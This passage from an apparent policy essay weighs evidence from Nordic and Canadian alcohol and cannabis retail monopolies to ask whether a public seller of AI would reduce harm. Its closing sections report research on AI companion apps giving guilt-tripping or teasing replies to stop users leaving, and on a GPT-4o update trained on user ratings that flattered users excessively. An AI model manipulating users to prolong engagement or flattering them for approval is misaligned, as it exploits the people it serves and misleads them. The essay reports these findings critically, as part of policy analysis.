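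The reversal makes this a better test than most. Growing incomes could explain a rise over the 1960s, but they would be unlikely to cause a fall as soon as the beer left the shelves. But the study had no control country, and other influences on drinking also changed in the late 1970s. *The public-private decision for alcohol retail systems* (Sherk, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) cites separate research in which hospital stays for alcohol use disorders fell after the beer's withdrawal, so there is also some evidence on harm.

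### Saturday opening

Sweden planned its next change almost as an experiment. In February 2000, Systembolaget began opening on Saturdays in six regions, including Stockholm and Skåne. Seven other regions kept their shops closed on Saturdays as a control. Seven more lay between the two groups as a buffer, so that people in the control regions would be less likely to drive to an open shop. Systembolaget extended Saturday opening to the whole country in July 2001.

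Drinking rose by about 4%. Stockwell and colleagues pooled studies from several countries and estimated a 3.4% increase for an extra day of sale. The effect on harm is much less certain. *Heterogeneous effects of increased availability of alcohol on hospitalization* (Almquist, Brännström and colleagues, 2024) reports that early studies of the reform had inconsistent findings on drink-driving, violence and other crime. In a 2021 study of longer opening hours at Swedish alcohol shops, Avdic and von Hinke looked at hospital admissions, deaths, traffic accidents and sick leave, and found no notable effect on health even though people drank more.

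Almquist and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They followed 1.78 million people aged 20 to 40 and counted hospital stays due to accidents, self-harm, assault and similar causes. They compared the change in the Saturday regions with the change in the control regions, from 15 months before the reform to 15 months after it. They found that Saturday opening raised the risk of such a stay by 7.5%. The rise was 17.7% among people of Finnish origin, who drink more on average, and there was no measurable effect among people of Middle Eastern origin, who drink much less. Stays for cancer, which a few extra Saturdays of drinking should not affect, did not change.

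That pattern is what one would expect if alcohol were the cause, but the size is surprising. With 4% more drinking and the usual relationship between drinking and harm, the expected rise would be about 2%. Averaging the quarterly rates that Almquist and colleagues publish shows where the rest comes from:

| Hospital stays per 100,000 people per quarter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with Saturday opening | 214 | 216 |
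| Control regions | 227 | 213 |

Stays barely rose in the regions where shops opened on Saturdays. Most of the estimated effect is a fall in the control regions, which the method assumes would also have happened in the Saturday regions if their shops had stayed shut. That assumption may be wrong, because the two groups of regions had followed different trends further back before the reform. The researchers advise caution about the 7.5% figure for this reason. The trends did match for people of Finnish origin, and about two fifths of the effect in that group was an actual increase in the Saturday regions. The 17.7% figure is therefore more trustworthy than the 7.5%, though it applies to a small and unusually vulnerable group.

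### Finland's loosening since 2018

Finland has since moved more drinks out of its monopoly. From January 2018 grocers could sell drinks with up to 5.5% alcohol, rather than 4.7%, including mixed drinks made from spirits. From June 2024 they could also sell fermented drinks of up to 8%, such as beer, cider and weak wine.

The 2018 law also let bars sell takeaway alcohol and serve until four in the morning instead of three, according to *Reframing Harm and Evidence*, a study of the lobbying around the law. The government raised alcohol taxes at the same time, as the Finnish competition authority, KKV (2024), points out in its evaluation. Higher taxes would tend to reduce drinking while easier access increased it.

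*On the Effects of the 2018 Alcohol Act Reform* (Kosonen, Jysmä and colleagues, 2024) used detailed sales data from Finnish grocery chains and Alko, with Systembolaget's sales in Sweden as a control to separate the reform's effects from other trends. Finns bought far more of the drinks newly allowed in grocery stores as soon as the law changed. They also bought less of other alcohol, and total drinking does not appear to have risen. Because the reform came with a tax increase, the results show that the whole package did not noticeably raise consumption, but not that availability had no effect.

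The official figures for Finland, in litres of pure alcohol per person over 15, show no jump after either reform:

| Year | Total | Recorded | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 2019 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | no estimate | 6.9 | no estimate |

Customers responded to the 2024 change. Alko sold 14% fewer litres in June 2024 than in June 2023, or about 8% fewer after adjusting for one fewer Friday, MTV Uutiset reported. In 2025, consumption of strong beer (above 4.7%) rose by 5.5%, while consumption of every other type of drink fell. A switch to unrecorded drinking cannot easily explain the overall fall in 2024, because unrecorded drinking also fell that year, by 10.6%, according to *Alkoholijuomien kulutus 2024* (Jääskeläinen and Keski-Säntti, 2025). There is no official estimate of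 total drinking for 2025, because the survey of private imports moved from telephone interviews to an internet panel and the results are not comparable.

Timbro concludes that loosening the rules in Finland did not raise drinking or deaths as critics feared, and that Sweden should follow, but WHO calls Finland a warning. The totals so far support Timbro, though less strongly than they seem to. Recorded drinking in Finland has fallen almost every year since 2008, for reasons that probably have little to do with grocery shops, and it might have fallen faster without the reforms. The 2024 change was also fairly small, since ordinary wine is stronger than 8% and stayed with Alko.

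Annual figures do not yet reflect the law that let Alko open on Sundays from July 2026. The law also allows customers to order alcohol for delivery, according to 15min's *Suomija švelnina prekybos alkoholiu apribojimus*.

### What happened when North America privatised

American states and Canadian provinces have handed parts of their monopolies to private shops more often than the Nordic countries. Hahn and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research for the *Community Guide*, a series of reviews under the US Centers for Disease Control. They found 17 sufficiently good studies of 12 privatisations, a few of them outside North America. Sales of the privatised drink rose by a median of 44.4%, with results ranging from no change to a 305% rise.

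The 44.4% figure is the rise in sales of the privatised drinks, so quoting it alone can easily give the impression that total drinking rises by as much. In most of these cases a government privatised only one type of drink, often wine, and changed nothing else. Suppose wine makes up a fifth of the alcohol drunk in a state. A 44.4% rise in wine then adds 8.9% to total drinking. Sherk and colleagues report that sales of the drinks that stayed in the monopoly fell by a median of 2.2%, which takes off 1.8%. Total drinking therefore rises by about 7%, which is a real increase but only about a sixth of 44.4%. If the privatised drink made up three fifths of all alcohol, the rise would be about 26%.

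The sum is only an illustration, because the two medians come from a mixed set of places. Finland's reforms show how much the effect on total drinking can vary. In 1969, consumption of medium-strength beer rose by 242% and total drinking by 46%. In 2018, consumption of the drinks released from the monopoly rose, but total drinking apparently did not.

Researchers have disagreed about how drinking changed after Iowa allowed private shops to sell wine from July 1985. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder analysed monthly sales and reported in 1991 that wine consumption had risen by 93%, with no matching fall in beer or spirits. In 1992, the Iowa-based researchers Mulford, Ledolter and Fitzgerald re-examined the sales data and found no lasting increase in wine or total drinking.

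It is hard to say who was right. The figures recorded deliveries to shops, so hundreds of new shops stocking their shelves for the first time looked like a burst of drinking. Sweet, weak wine coolers were also becoming popular across the United States in those years. The estimated effect is small if analysts treat the first months as a temporary spike and allow for the popularity of wine coolers, but huge if they treat the whole rise as permanent. Both choices are defensible with only a year or two of data after the change, and the dispute is a good reason to distrust any precise figure from one state.

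Quebec provides the clearest null result. Its grocers began selling wine in 1978, and both Smart (1986) and Adrian and colleagues (1996) found that this did not increase drinking. The grocers could offer only a limited range of wines bottled in the province, and the monopoly kept its shops open with a better selection, so the privatisation may have given Quebecers little they could not already get.

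British Columbia let private liquor shops open alongside its government ones, and the mix varied across the province's 89 local areas. Drinking, alcohol-related deaths and alcohol-related hospital stays all increased where the private share of shops grew. The link with hospital stays remained after researchers allowed for changes in alcohol prices. Comparing many areas under one set of laws avoids some of the problems of a single before-and-after study, although private owners may have chosen to open where demand was already growing.

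### Forecasts of abolishing a monopoly

No Nordic country has abolished its monopoly, so estimates of what would happen if one did are forecasts. Stockwell and colleagues modelled two replacements for Systembolaget. In one, private liquor shops take over, with three times as many outlets. In the other, all of Sweden's 6,900 grocery shops sell alcohol. The researchers estimated how each policy factor, such as opening hours or the lowest price, would change, took the effect of each on drinking from earlier studies, and added the effects together.

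They then used two methods to estimate deaths based on how much people drink. The first uses medical research on the risk of each disease at each level of drinking. The second uses the historical link in Sweden between average drinking and deaths.

| Forecast change per year, with 95% intervals | Private liquor shops | Grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking per person | +20.0% (15.3 to 24.7) | +31.2% (25.1 to 37.3) |
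| Deaths, from disease risks | +763 (576 to 957) | +1,234 (974 to 1,501) |
| Deaths, from Swedish history | +850 (334 to 1,444) | +1,418 (543 to 2,505) |
| Hospital stays | +10,859 (8,493 to 13,140) | +16,118 (13,325 to 18,685) |

Stockwell and colleagues are more confident in their results because the two methods gave similar totals. The similarity is partly a coincidence. The historical method counts only deaths from cirrhosis, injury and suicide, while the disease method also counts deaths from cancers, heart disease and other causes. For private liquor shops, the historical method predicts 690 extra deaths from injury and suicide, and the disease method predicts 119 from injuries of all kinds. The totals are similar because the disease method predicts more deaths from other causes, mostly heart disease.

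Heart disease also inflates the percentages. The model assumes, as WHO's methods did at the time, that light drinking protects the heart, so it estimates that alcohol currently prevents a net 452 cardiovascular deaths a year. Heavier drinking removes much of that benefit, which accounts for 305 of the 763 extra deaths. Stockwell and colleagues note that many researchers now doubt the benefit exists. Excluding heart disease and diabetes, the forecast is about 460 extra deaths on a base of about 2,080, a rise of 22% instead of the published 47%.

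The researchers acknowledge other limits. They assume that the effects of different rules add up, although studies from the United States, Australia and Canada suggest that rules introduced together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Their intervals for deaths and hospital stays leave out some important sources of uncertainty, and they say that changing the model's assumptions could matter more than the random variation they did include. Only four of 754 articles on the number of shops met their quality standard. Other gaps would make the forecast too low. For example, they could not estimate the effect of laxer age checks in private shops.

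Systembolaget paid for much of this work. It commissioned *What are the public health and safety benefits* (Stockwell, Norström and colleagues, 2017), the report on which the forecast is based, and covered travel, research staff and a fee per meeting for all but two of the authors. A written agreement guaranteed their independence, and Systembolaget's staff attended no meetings and had no say in the methods. The report recommended keeping Systembolaget. This funding is a reason to want a similar study from a team with no connection to the company, although it does not make the numbers wrong, and anyone can check them using the published assumptions.

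Sherk and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the Swedish model, did the same for Finland with 2018 as the base year. If grocers sold all alcohol, they forecast 9.0% more drinking and 562 more deaths a year (interval 57 to 1,067). The increase is smaller than in Sweden because Finnish grocers already sold so much alcohol. If Finland widened its monopoly to cover everything above 3.5%, as in Sweden, they forecast that drinking would fall by 15.8% and deaths by 834. That scenario also cuts Alko's weekly hours from 69 to 50 and closes about a third of its shops, so the forecast reflects tighter access as well as a wider monopoly.

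Alko provided some of the data for the Finnish model, and one of the authors belonged to a research foundation that receives money from Alko. The researchers assume that any change in drinking happened long enough ago to have had its full effect on slow diseases such as cirrhosis, so not all the forecast deaths would occur in the first year. They leave out harm to people other than the drinker, such as neglect of drinkers' children.

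### Comparing countries

WHO's 2025 study compares the monopoly countries with the rest of Europe. In 2019, people over 15 in the EU drank an average of 11.0 litres of pure alcohol, and Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland were all well below that. Sweden, Norway and Iceland also had some of the lowest rates of death and illness from alcohol. In Denmark, which has no monopoly, 59% of 15- and 16-year-olds had drunk heavily in the past 30 days, compared with 20% in Sweden and 8% in Iceland.

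The contrast with Denmark is striking because the countries are otherwise so similar, but it is weaker among adults. Denmark's total alcohol consumption was only slightly above Sweden's, and both were below the EU average. Italians and Greeks drank less than Swedes, although their countries have no monopoly. Finland has a monopoly, yet its burden of illness from alcohol was slightly above the EU average, and both Finland and Iceland had more adult binge drinking than the EU as a whole.

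WHO explains the Finnish result partly by Alko's longer hours and by the stronger drinks in grocery shops, which leave Alko with only 39% of recorded sales. That may be part of the explanation, but Norway had the lowest consumption of the four countries even though its monopoly sells only half of the country's recorded alcohol, a smaller share than in Sweden or Iceland. Finland also has a long tradition of drinking a lot of spirits on a few occasions, which does more damage than the same amount of wine with meals.

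Taxes are an even bigger problem for the comparison, because the monopoly countries also tax alcohol heavily, and taxes can affect drinking a lot. In 2004, for example, Finland cut alcohol taxes by a third on average because neighbouring Estonia, where alcohol was cheap, was about to join the EU. Finland also had to let travellers bring in almost unlimited amounts of alcohol from other EU countries. Alko kept its monopoly throughout, but total drinking rose by about 10% that year, according to *Living Alone and Alcohol-Related Mortality*.

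Low drinking may be partly a cause of the monopolies as well as a result of them. Countries with strong temperance movements were more likely to set up monopolies, and also had more people who drank little or nothing. WHO credits the whole package of taxes, monopolies, advertising limits and health care for the low levels of harm, which is a fairer reading of its figures than crediting the monopolies alone.

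### How strong the evidence is

The claims within premise 2 differ a great deal in how well the research supports them:

| Claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Putting a drink into more shops raises sales of that drink | Strong. Most studies find it, though Quebec is an exception. |
| Easier access raises total drinking | Fairly strong for big changes such as Finland's in 1969. Small changes have had small effects or none that researchers could detect. |
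| A large change in a country's drinking changes harm | Strong, from Denmark, the Soviet Union and long national records. |
| A small change in availability changes harm | Mixed. Swedish studies of longer opening hours have reached different conclusions about health. |
| Abolishing Systembolaget would raise drinking and deaths | Likely, because hours and the number of shops would change so much. The exact figures depend heavily on assumptions. |
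| Nordic countries suffer less harm because of their monopolies | Weak, because taxes and culture differ too. |

Premise 2 is probably true of strict monopolies such as Sweden's. However, the natural experiments mostly test the effect of how easily people can buy alcohol, and a public seller can make that easier too. Systembolaget did this by opening on Saturdays, and Finland's rural monopoly shops probably added to the rise in drinking after 1969.

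## How much of the effect comes from removing the profit motive

Strict alcohol monopolies probably reduce drinking, but besides removing the profit motive, they limit the number of shops and their opening hours. Premise 3 is that the missing profit motive is a main reason for the reduction. The limits on shops and hours could matter more, and a government could impose them on private sellers too.

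Stockwell and colleagues forecast what would happen if private liquor shops replaced Systembolaget. Their forecast helps to separate these explanations because they published a figure for each of its six policy levers, which are the things a sales system sets, such as opening hours or the minimum price.

### The Swedish forecast, lever by lever

| Lever | Assumed change | Basis for the assumption | Effect on recorded drinking |
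|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shops | Three times as many | Sweden's privatised pharmacies, and Canada | +9.47% |
| Sunday trading | One extra 12-hour day | Researchers' assumption | +1.01% |
| Hours, Monday to Saturday | 72 a week instead of 50 | Private shops in British Columbia | +3.83% |
| Average price | Up 1.4% to 6.0%, depending on the drink | Privatisation in Alberta | −2.83% |
| Lowest price | Down 12.5% to 20.6%, depending on the drink | Price survey in British Columbia | +13.34% |
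| Promotions | Half the reverse of an advertising ban | Study of US states | +2.50% |
| Sum | | | +27.32% |

The sum is larger than the headline forecast of 20.0% because it covers only recorded drinking. The researchers assumed that people who bought more in Sweden would buy less elsewhere, so that each 1% rise in recorded drinking would cut unrecorded drinking by 0.197%. A 27.3% rise would then cut it by 5.4%. The published total implies that unrecorded alcohol made up about 22.4% of all drinking, which gives:

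0.776 × 27.3% − 0.224 × 5.4% = 20.0%

The number of shops and the lowest price make up 83% of the sum. Promotions, which most directly reflect a seller's wish to sell more, make up 9%. That 9% is partly a guess, because the researchers found no way to measure how hard private shops would market alcohol. Instead, they took an estimate of the effect of an advertising ban, reversed it and halved it.

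None of the six figures measures the effect of ownership. Stockwell and colleagues assumed that private owners would loosen the controls, then estimated the effect of looser controls. If the Swedish state itself opened three times as many shops, the same calculation would add the same 9.47%.

The largest figure, for the lowest price, is also one of the least reliable. It relies on a 2010 survey of 150 private shops in British Columbia, reported in *Price of getting high* by Stockwell, Vallance and colleagues. One wine cost $1.51 per standard drink in government shops. The cheapest of the 118 private shops that stocked it charged $1.32, or 12.6% less, but the average private shop charged $1.78. The 12.6% difference is almost exactly the fall in wine prices that the Swedish forecast assumes, so the forecast seems to treat the cheapest shop's price as one that every customer could get.

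The researchers then applied estimates of how buyers in Saskatchewan responded when the government raised minimum prices. On those estimates, a 19.9% fall in the lowest beer price increases beer sales by 27.6%. The 13.34% estimate is probably too high, because a legal minimum affects every shop in a province, while a bargain in one shop affects the people who live near it.

### Strict licences instead of a monopoly

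The same figures give a rough estimate of what a licensing law could do. Suppose Sweden sold Systembolaget to private owners but capped the number of shops at today's level and made today's lowest prices a legal minimum. Owners could still choose their hours, open on Sundays and run promotions. Those freedoms would add 4.5% to recorded drinking and 3.3% to total drinking, so the shop cap and minimum prices would prevent five sixths of the forecast increase.

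If the law also fixed opening hours and banned promotions, the only remaining change would be higher average prices, and the forecast would become a 2% *fall* in drinking. That figure shouldn't be taken literally. It is negative because the model has no term for sellers' motives and because private shops tend to charge more. In the report behind the forecast, Stockwell and colleagues acknowledge that prices are generally lower under a government monopoly than in a privatised system. A seller that takes little profit can pass the saving on to its customers, which is a drawback if the aim is to make them buy less.

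Several Canadian governments already set limits of this kind. *Alcohol, No Ordinary Commodity* reports that Saskatchewan and Yukon tie the number of liquor outlets to population, and that Manitoba sets minimum prices by the amount of pure alcohol in a drink. Thompson, Stockwell and colleagues report in *Reducing Alcohol-Related Harms and Costs in British Columbia* that the province stopped issuing new licences for private liquor shops in 2006 and in 2012 extended the freeze to 2022.

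### Whether private sellers would lobby the rules away

Stockwell and colleagues accept that strict rules on private shops could work in theory, but they argue that a private market contains more companies with an interest in weak rules, and that these companies lobby more effectively than anyone does in a monopoly state. Their example is Scotland, whose parliament decided in 2012 to set a minimum price per unit of alcohol, a policy that legal challenges from the industry delayed by six years. A government with a monopoly can change its prices almost at once.

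Scotland got its minimum price after a long wait of six years, and it kept its private shops. The Scotch Whisky Association, a trade body for producers, led the court case against the minimum price. Producers stay in business under a retail monopoly, so a Scottish Systembolaget would have faced the same opponent, although it might have raised its own prices without a new law.

One case also cannot show that rules last longer under a monopoly. That would require comparing how often governments weaken their rules under each system, and there are examples on both sides. Saskatchewan allowed only 51 private cannabis shops, assigned by lottery, but later removed the cap, and the number of shops rose steeply. In British Columbia, the government cut back its checks on sales to minors. David Eby, then an opposition politician, suggested that the government had already angered liquor retailers with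 other changes to the law, according to BIV's *Victoria reduces inspections for serving minors alcohol, issues fewer fines* (2016). This is weak evidence of lobbying because it is a political opponent's theory about the government's motives.

Public monopolies also loosen their controls. Quebec's alcohol monopoly began in 1921 and once ran 64 shops that kept the bottles behind cages. It now has more than 800 points of sale, offers a loyalty card and advertises. Luigi Servadio and Jacob Östberg studied Swedish alcohol policy from 1855 to 1995 and found that the state's control of the industry was limited and gradually declined. Jönköping University's *Sweden's alcohol policy* quotes Servadio as saying that regulating consumption has been easier than regulating companies, which adapted, expanded and influenced politics.

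British Columbia's freeze on new licences suggests that shop owners' lobbying depends on which rule is at stake. A cap on the number of shops protects existing owners from competition, so they may well defend it. They have much more to gain from fighting shorter hours or higher minimum prices.

Removing private sellers may help mainly by making strict limits easier to pass and keep. This lobbying argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. It also changes what premise 3 needs to claim, because the case for a public seller of AI would then depend on showing that AI companies would gradually weaken the conditions in their licences and that a public body would not.

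### Public and private liquor shops in British Columbia

British Columbia comes closer to a test of ownership, because government and private shops there sell the same drinks to the same population. Macdonald, Treno and colleagues compared 199 government shops with 977 private ones in *A comparison of private and government-controlled liquor stores in British Columbia* (2012). The private shops had higher average prices, stayed open longer and were more likely to chill their drinks.

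Both the private owners and the government wanted revenue. BIV reports that the provincial company that runs the government shops and supplies the private ones expected to make $898 million in profit in the 2015–16 financial year, all of it for the general budget. The province can therefore be used to compare selling for private profit with selling for public revenue, but not to test a seller with no financial interest in sales.

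The 2010 survey reports that private shops charged 10% to 15% more than government shops on average, although the seven drinks it lists work out at 13% to 26% more. For each product, at least one private shop matched or undercut the government price. The official minimum retail prices applied only to government shops, so private shops could charge less as long as they kept to a minimum mark-up. A licensing law could have applied the minimum prices to private shops too. According to the B.C. government's *Beer mongering*, private shops bought their stock from the province at 16% below the government's shelf price, which limited how far they could compete on price.

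*Alcohol Outlet Densities and Alcohol Price* (Treno, Ponicki and colleagues, 2013) found that private shops with more private competitors nearby had lower average prices. The price of any given brand did not fall, so these shops seem to have stocked cheaper brands. A single seller would have less reason to do so, which is modest evidence that competition between sellers matters in addition to the number of shops.

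Age checks are a better measure of how a seller behaves, because staff have to turn away a paying customer. The Tyee (2010) reports that in 2010 the province sent young-looking adults to shops to see whether staff would ask for two pieces of identification. From 2011 it sent minors. The later results come from Leyne's *Minors uncover liquor law infractions*, the B.C. government (2012) and BIV's *Hospitality industry pushes back on harsh fines for serving liquor to minors*.

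| Year | Government shops that passed | Private sellers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (two pieces of ID) | 55% | 27% |
| 2011–12 | 96% of 98 | 83% of 344 |
| 2013–14 | 82% of 33 | 78% of 130 |
| 2024–25 | 88% of 26 | 85% of 734, including pubs and restaurants |

Government shops did better every time, but their lead shrank from 28 points to 3. Much of the later narrowing happened because government shops got worse. In 2024–25, one more failure in the 26 inspections of government shops would have erased the lead. Sellers that failed risked penalties ranging from a $7,500 fine to a month's closure, which gave private owners a financial reason to be careful.

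Systembolaget and similar monopolies refuse more than 95% of underage customers, according to Stockwell and colleagues. If the tests are comparable, Systembolaget outperforms British Columbia's public shops by a wider margin than those shops now outperform private ones. Its instructions and training may matter more than state ownership. Age checks, which the Swedish forecast leaves out, could be the most relevant part of the comparison for AI that attackers might misuse.

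The evidence on harm in British Columbia cannot separate the effect of private ownership from the effect of easier access to alcohol. *Alcohol beverage control, privatization and the geographic distribution of alcohol outlets* cites a finding that alcohol-related deaths rose by 3.25% for each 20% increase in the density of private shops, but an area with more private shops usually has more shops in total.

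### Cannabis in Quebec and Ontario

Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018 and let each province choose how to sell it. Quebec uses a public monopoly, the Société québécoise du cannabis (SQDC), whose legal mission is to move buyers away from illegal dealers without encouraging them to consume more. In Ontario, private companies run the shops and the province runs online sales.

The SQDC, Quebec's cannabis monopoly, is much closer to disinterested management than British Columbia's liquor shops are. It has no sales targets and pays no sales bonuses, according to *Preventing Mission Drift and Commercialization of Government Cannabis Monopolies* (Rychert, Gagnon and colleagues), which is based on 2022 interviews with 34 officials, researchers, producers and others. Its profits go to a fund for combating addiction, which must spend at least 51% of its revenue on cannabis prevention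 and research. By contrast, Quebec's alcohol monopoly has sales targets and bonuses, and its profits go into the general budget.

The province therefore has two public sellers with different incentives. The alcohol seller advertises and has over 800 points of sale, while the SQDC had 108 shops in December 2025 and offers no discounts. This suggests incentives matter even when the state owns the shops, though the law bans cannabis promotions anyway and the alcohol monopoly has had a century to grow. The SQDC is also expanding. It offers 90-minute delivery in a growing number of regions, according to Policy Options, and began selling cannabis vapes in November 2025. A seller without a profit motive can still seek more customers if its task is to win them from illegal dealers.

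*Provincial differences before and after 'recreational' cannabis legalization* (Hammond, 2024) used annual surveys from 2018 to 2023, with 94,278 respondents in total, and found that cannabis use was lowest in Quebec and had risen less there than elsewhere. Quebec's own survey found that 17% of people used cannabis in 2025, up from 14% in 2018, while use among those aged 15 to 20 fell from 28% to 19% (McGill University's *Experts*, 2026).

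Hammond attributes Quebec's results to its whole set of rules. Quebec has a minimum age of 21, a potency limit, a ban on cannabis sweets and fewer shops, and a province could apply all of these to private sellers. *Québec's not-profit distribution regime and public health* (Gagnon, 2024) sorted 1,070 measures from 97 documents into favourable, neutral and unfavourable. Quebec had less unfavourable results for use and harm than six other Canadian provinces and US states. But this count ignores the size of each result, and Gagnon also attributes the difference to several rules at once.

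Quebec looks much worse in hospital data. *Changes in Cannabis-Attributable Hospitalizations Following Nonmedical Cannabis Legalization in Canada* (Myran, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital stays in four provinces from January 2015 to March 2021, adjusting for age and sex.

| Monthly hospital stays due to cannabis, per 100,000 people | Quebec | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 5.71 | 1.51 |
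| March 2021 | 11.84 | 2.01 |
| Change per month before legalisation | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Change per month, October 2018 to February 2020 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Immediate jump in March 2020 | +0.55 (−0.34 to 1.45) | +0.38 (0.0 to 0.69) |

Hospital stays more than doubled in Quebec, but they were already rising ten times as fast there as in Ontario before any legal cannabis shop opened. The increase slowed after legalisation. In March 2020, when shops and products were spreading in much of Canada, the jump in Quebec was not statistically significant. As a share of hospital admissions, though, the jump was significant and larger than Ontario's (4.95 per 1,000 admissions against 1.71). The pandemic began that month and changed who went to hospital.

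Quebec also had about five times Ontario's rate of hospital stays, although a smaller share of its people used cannabis. Hospitals in the two provinces probably record cannabis differently. The study is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that public shops cause less harm.

The most recent comparison of the shops themselves, *Comparing cannabis retail systems in Canada* (Childs and Christ, 2026), used automated programs to collect 21,259 offers of dried cannabis from retailers' websites in June 2024. The offers came from four provinces with private shops, including Ontario, and four with mainly government shops, including Quebec. Average prices were almost identical, at $6.46 a gram in private systems and $6.50 in government ones. The private systems had nearly four times as many shops per person and a wider choice of products.

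Childs and Christ also report that private systems have done better at drawing users away from illegal sellers, whereas Hammond found that Quebec's legal share was similar to other provinces'. Childs and Christ did not adjust for differences in demand between provinces, and they recorded what shops offered rather than what people bought. Even so, the equal prices and very unequal number of shops fit the Swedish forecast, which emphasized access.

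Ontario is also a case where access varied but ownership did not, since all of its cannabis shops were private. *Effect of Nonmedical Cannabis Legalization and Exposure to Retail Stores* (2025) examined emergency visits due to cannabis in the province from 2017 to 2022. Neighbourhoods exposed to the shops had higher rates of such visits, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Neighborhood exposure to cannabis stores increases cannabis related emergency department visits*. A difference in ownership cannot explain this result, and a rule limiting private shops might have prevented some of the visits.

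### Producers still profit from higher sales

A retail monopoly removes the profit motive from the shop but not from the companies that supply it. In June 2026 the Swedish consumer agency criticised Noos, a spirits importer, for promoting a Danish vodka on Instagram as "Systembolaget's cheapest". According to *"Systembolagets billigaste vodka" får hård kritik* (Yttergren, 2026), the agency considered the advertising intrusive and said it encouraged drinking. Noos took the advertisement off Instagram, but it remained visible elsewhere online.

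Systembolaget would never run such an advertisement, but its pricing formula makes the slogan possible. All Systembolaget shops charge the same prices, so the cheapest vodka on the list is the cheapest in any Swedish shop. The formula also rewards suppliers for cutting prices. If a supplier lowers its price by 10 kronor, the shelf price falls by more than 10, because the percentage mark-up and VAT fall too.

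Private companies can therefore still compete to offer the lowest price, the factor with the largest effect in the Swedish forecast, even though the shop has no incentive to sell more. AI developers supplying a public seller would have a similar motive to compete on price. For alcohol, Stockwell and colleagues recommend a minimum price per standard drink that rises with the cost of living, a rule that would work equally well in private shops.

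## AI services whose harm grows with use

Some people chat with an AI companion for a few minutes a week, and others for hours a day. Drinking follows a similar pattern, so companions, and general chatbots used as companions, are the best case for premise 4. For the premise to hold, harm must grow with use. The companies' pursuit of profit must also be part of why people use these services so much, or removing it would achieve little.

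### How companies earn from heavy use

An app that shows advertisements earns more the longer its users stay, and one that sells extras gets more chances to sell them. Subscriptions reward longer use less directly, because the fee stays the same however much a subscriber talks, while the company pays for the computing power used in every reply.

Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month. Light users cost $2 a month to serve and a fifth of them cancel each month, so they stay five months on average and bring in $40 after costs. Regular users cost $4 a month, but only a tenth cancel each month, so they stay ten months and bring in $60. Someone who talks all day and costs $11 a month loses the company money for as long as they stay. A company that sells subscriptions therefore gains more from users' attachment than from their hours, whereas one that sells advertising gains from their hours. A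 wine shop makes money on every bottle, so it never loses money on its heaviest buyers.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, see no apparent economic reason for the big AI companies to encourage people to disengage. That slightly overstates the case, because a company that charges a flat fee has a reason to limit its most expensive users. But it has no reason to make the profitable ones less attached. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, adds that companies are increasingly turning to advertising, and that a company that makes its product less absorbing loses users to competitors that don't.

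The largest AI companies deny that they pursue users' time for its own sake. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The next month, Anthropic said it would keep advertisements out of its chatbot Claude, partly because advertising would give the company a reason to maximise engagement. Outsiders cannot check such statements without seeing the product teams' targets.

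### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user wants to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. It did this 200 times for each app, and the researchers judged whether the chatbot's last reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something worth staying for, and a few ignored the goodbye.

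| App | Advertisements | Paid extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose but may still make a profit. It had no advertisements or paid extras and never tried to keep anyone from leaving, as expected from premise 4. But Flourish is also a mental wellness app, so either its purpose or its finances could explain the result. Among the other five apps, the source of revenue was a poor predictor of how often they tried to keep users from leaving, since Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate.

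The audit also cannot show that the companies wanted these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters shown on the screen, and on Character.AI, users create the characters. A character written as a jealous lover may well beg people to stay, whatever the company intended. But a company that makes money from long conversations has little reason to stop it.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds, about 80 seconds longer. The other four manipulative replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement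 of up to 14 times, can only come from counting messages, not time.

Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the teasing reply, and anger made participants write more after each of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

In three sets of chat logs, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. The share was over half in very long conversations, so the people who talk most would get these replies to their goodbyes most often.

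Pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye can also cost a company money. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. A company that planned years ahead might drop these tactics even if no regulator asked it to. But companion apps lose many of their users over time, and a company that expects to lose a customer soon has less reason to worry about annoying them.

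### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can also keep people using it by agreeing with them. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate flattery highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model praise users far too readily. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

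Bernstein cites an experiment that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that measured only ratings and return visits would conclude that the flattering model was the better product.

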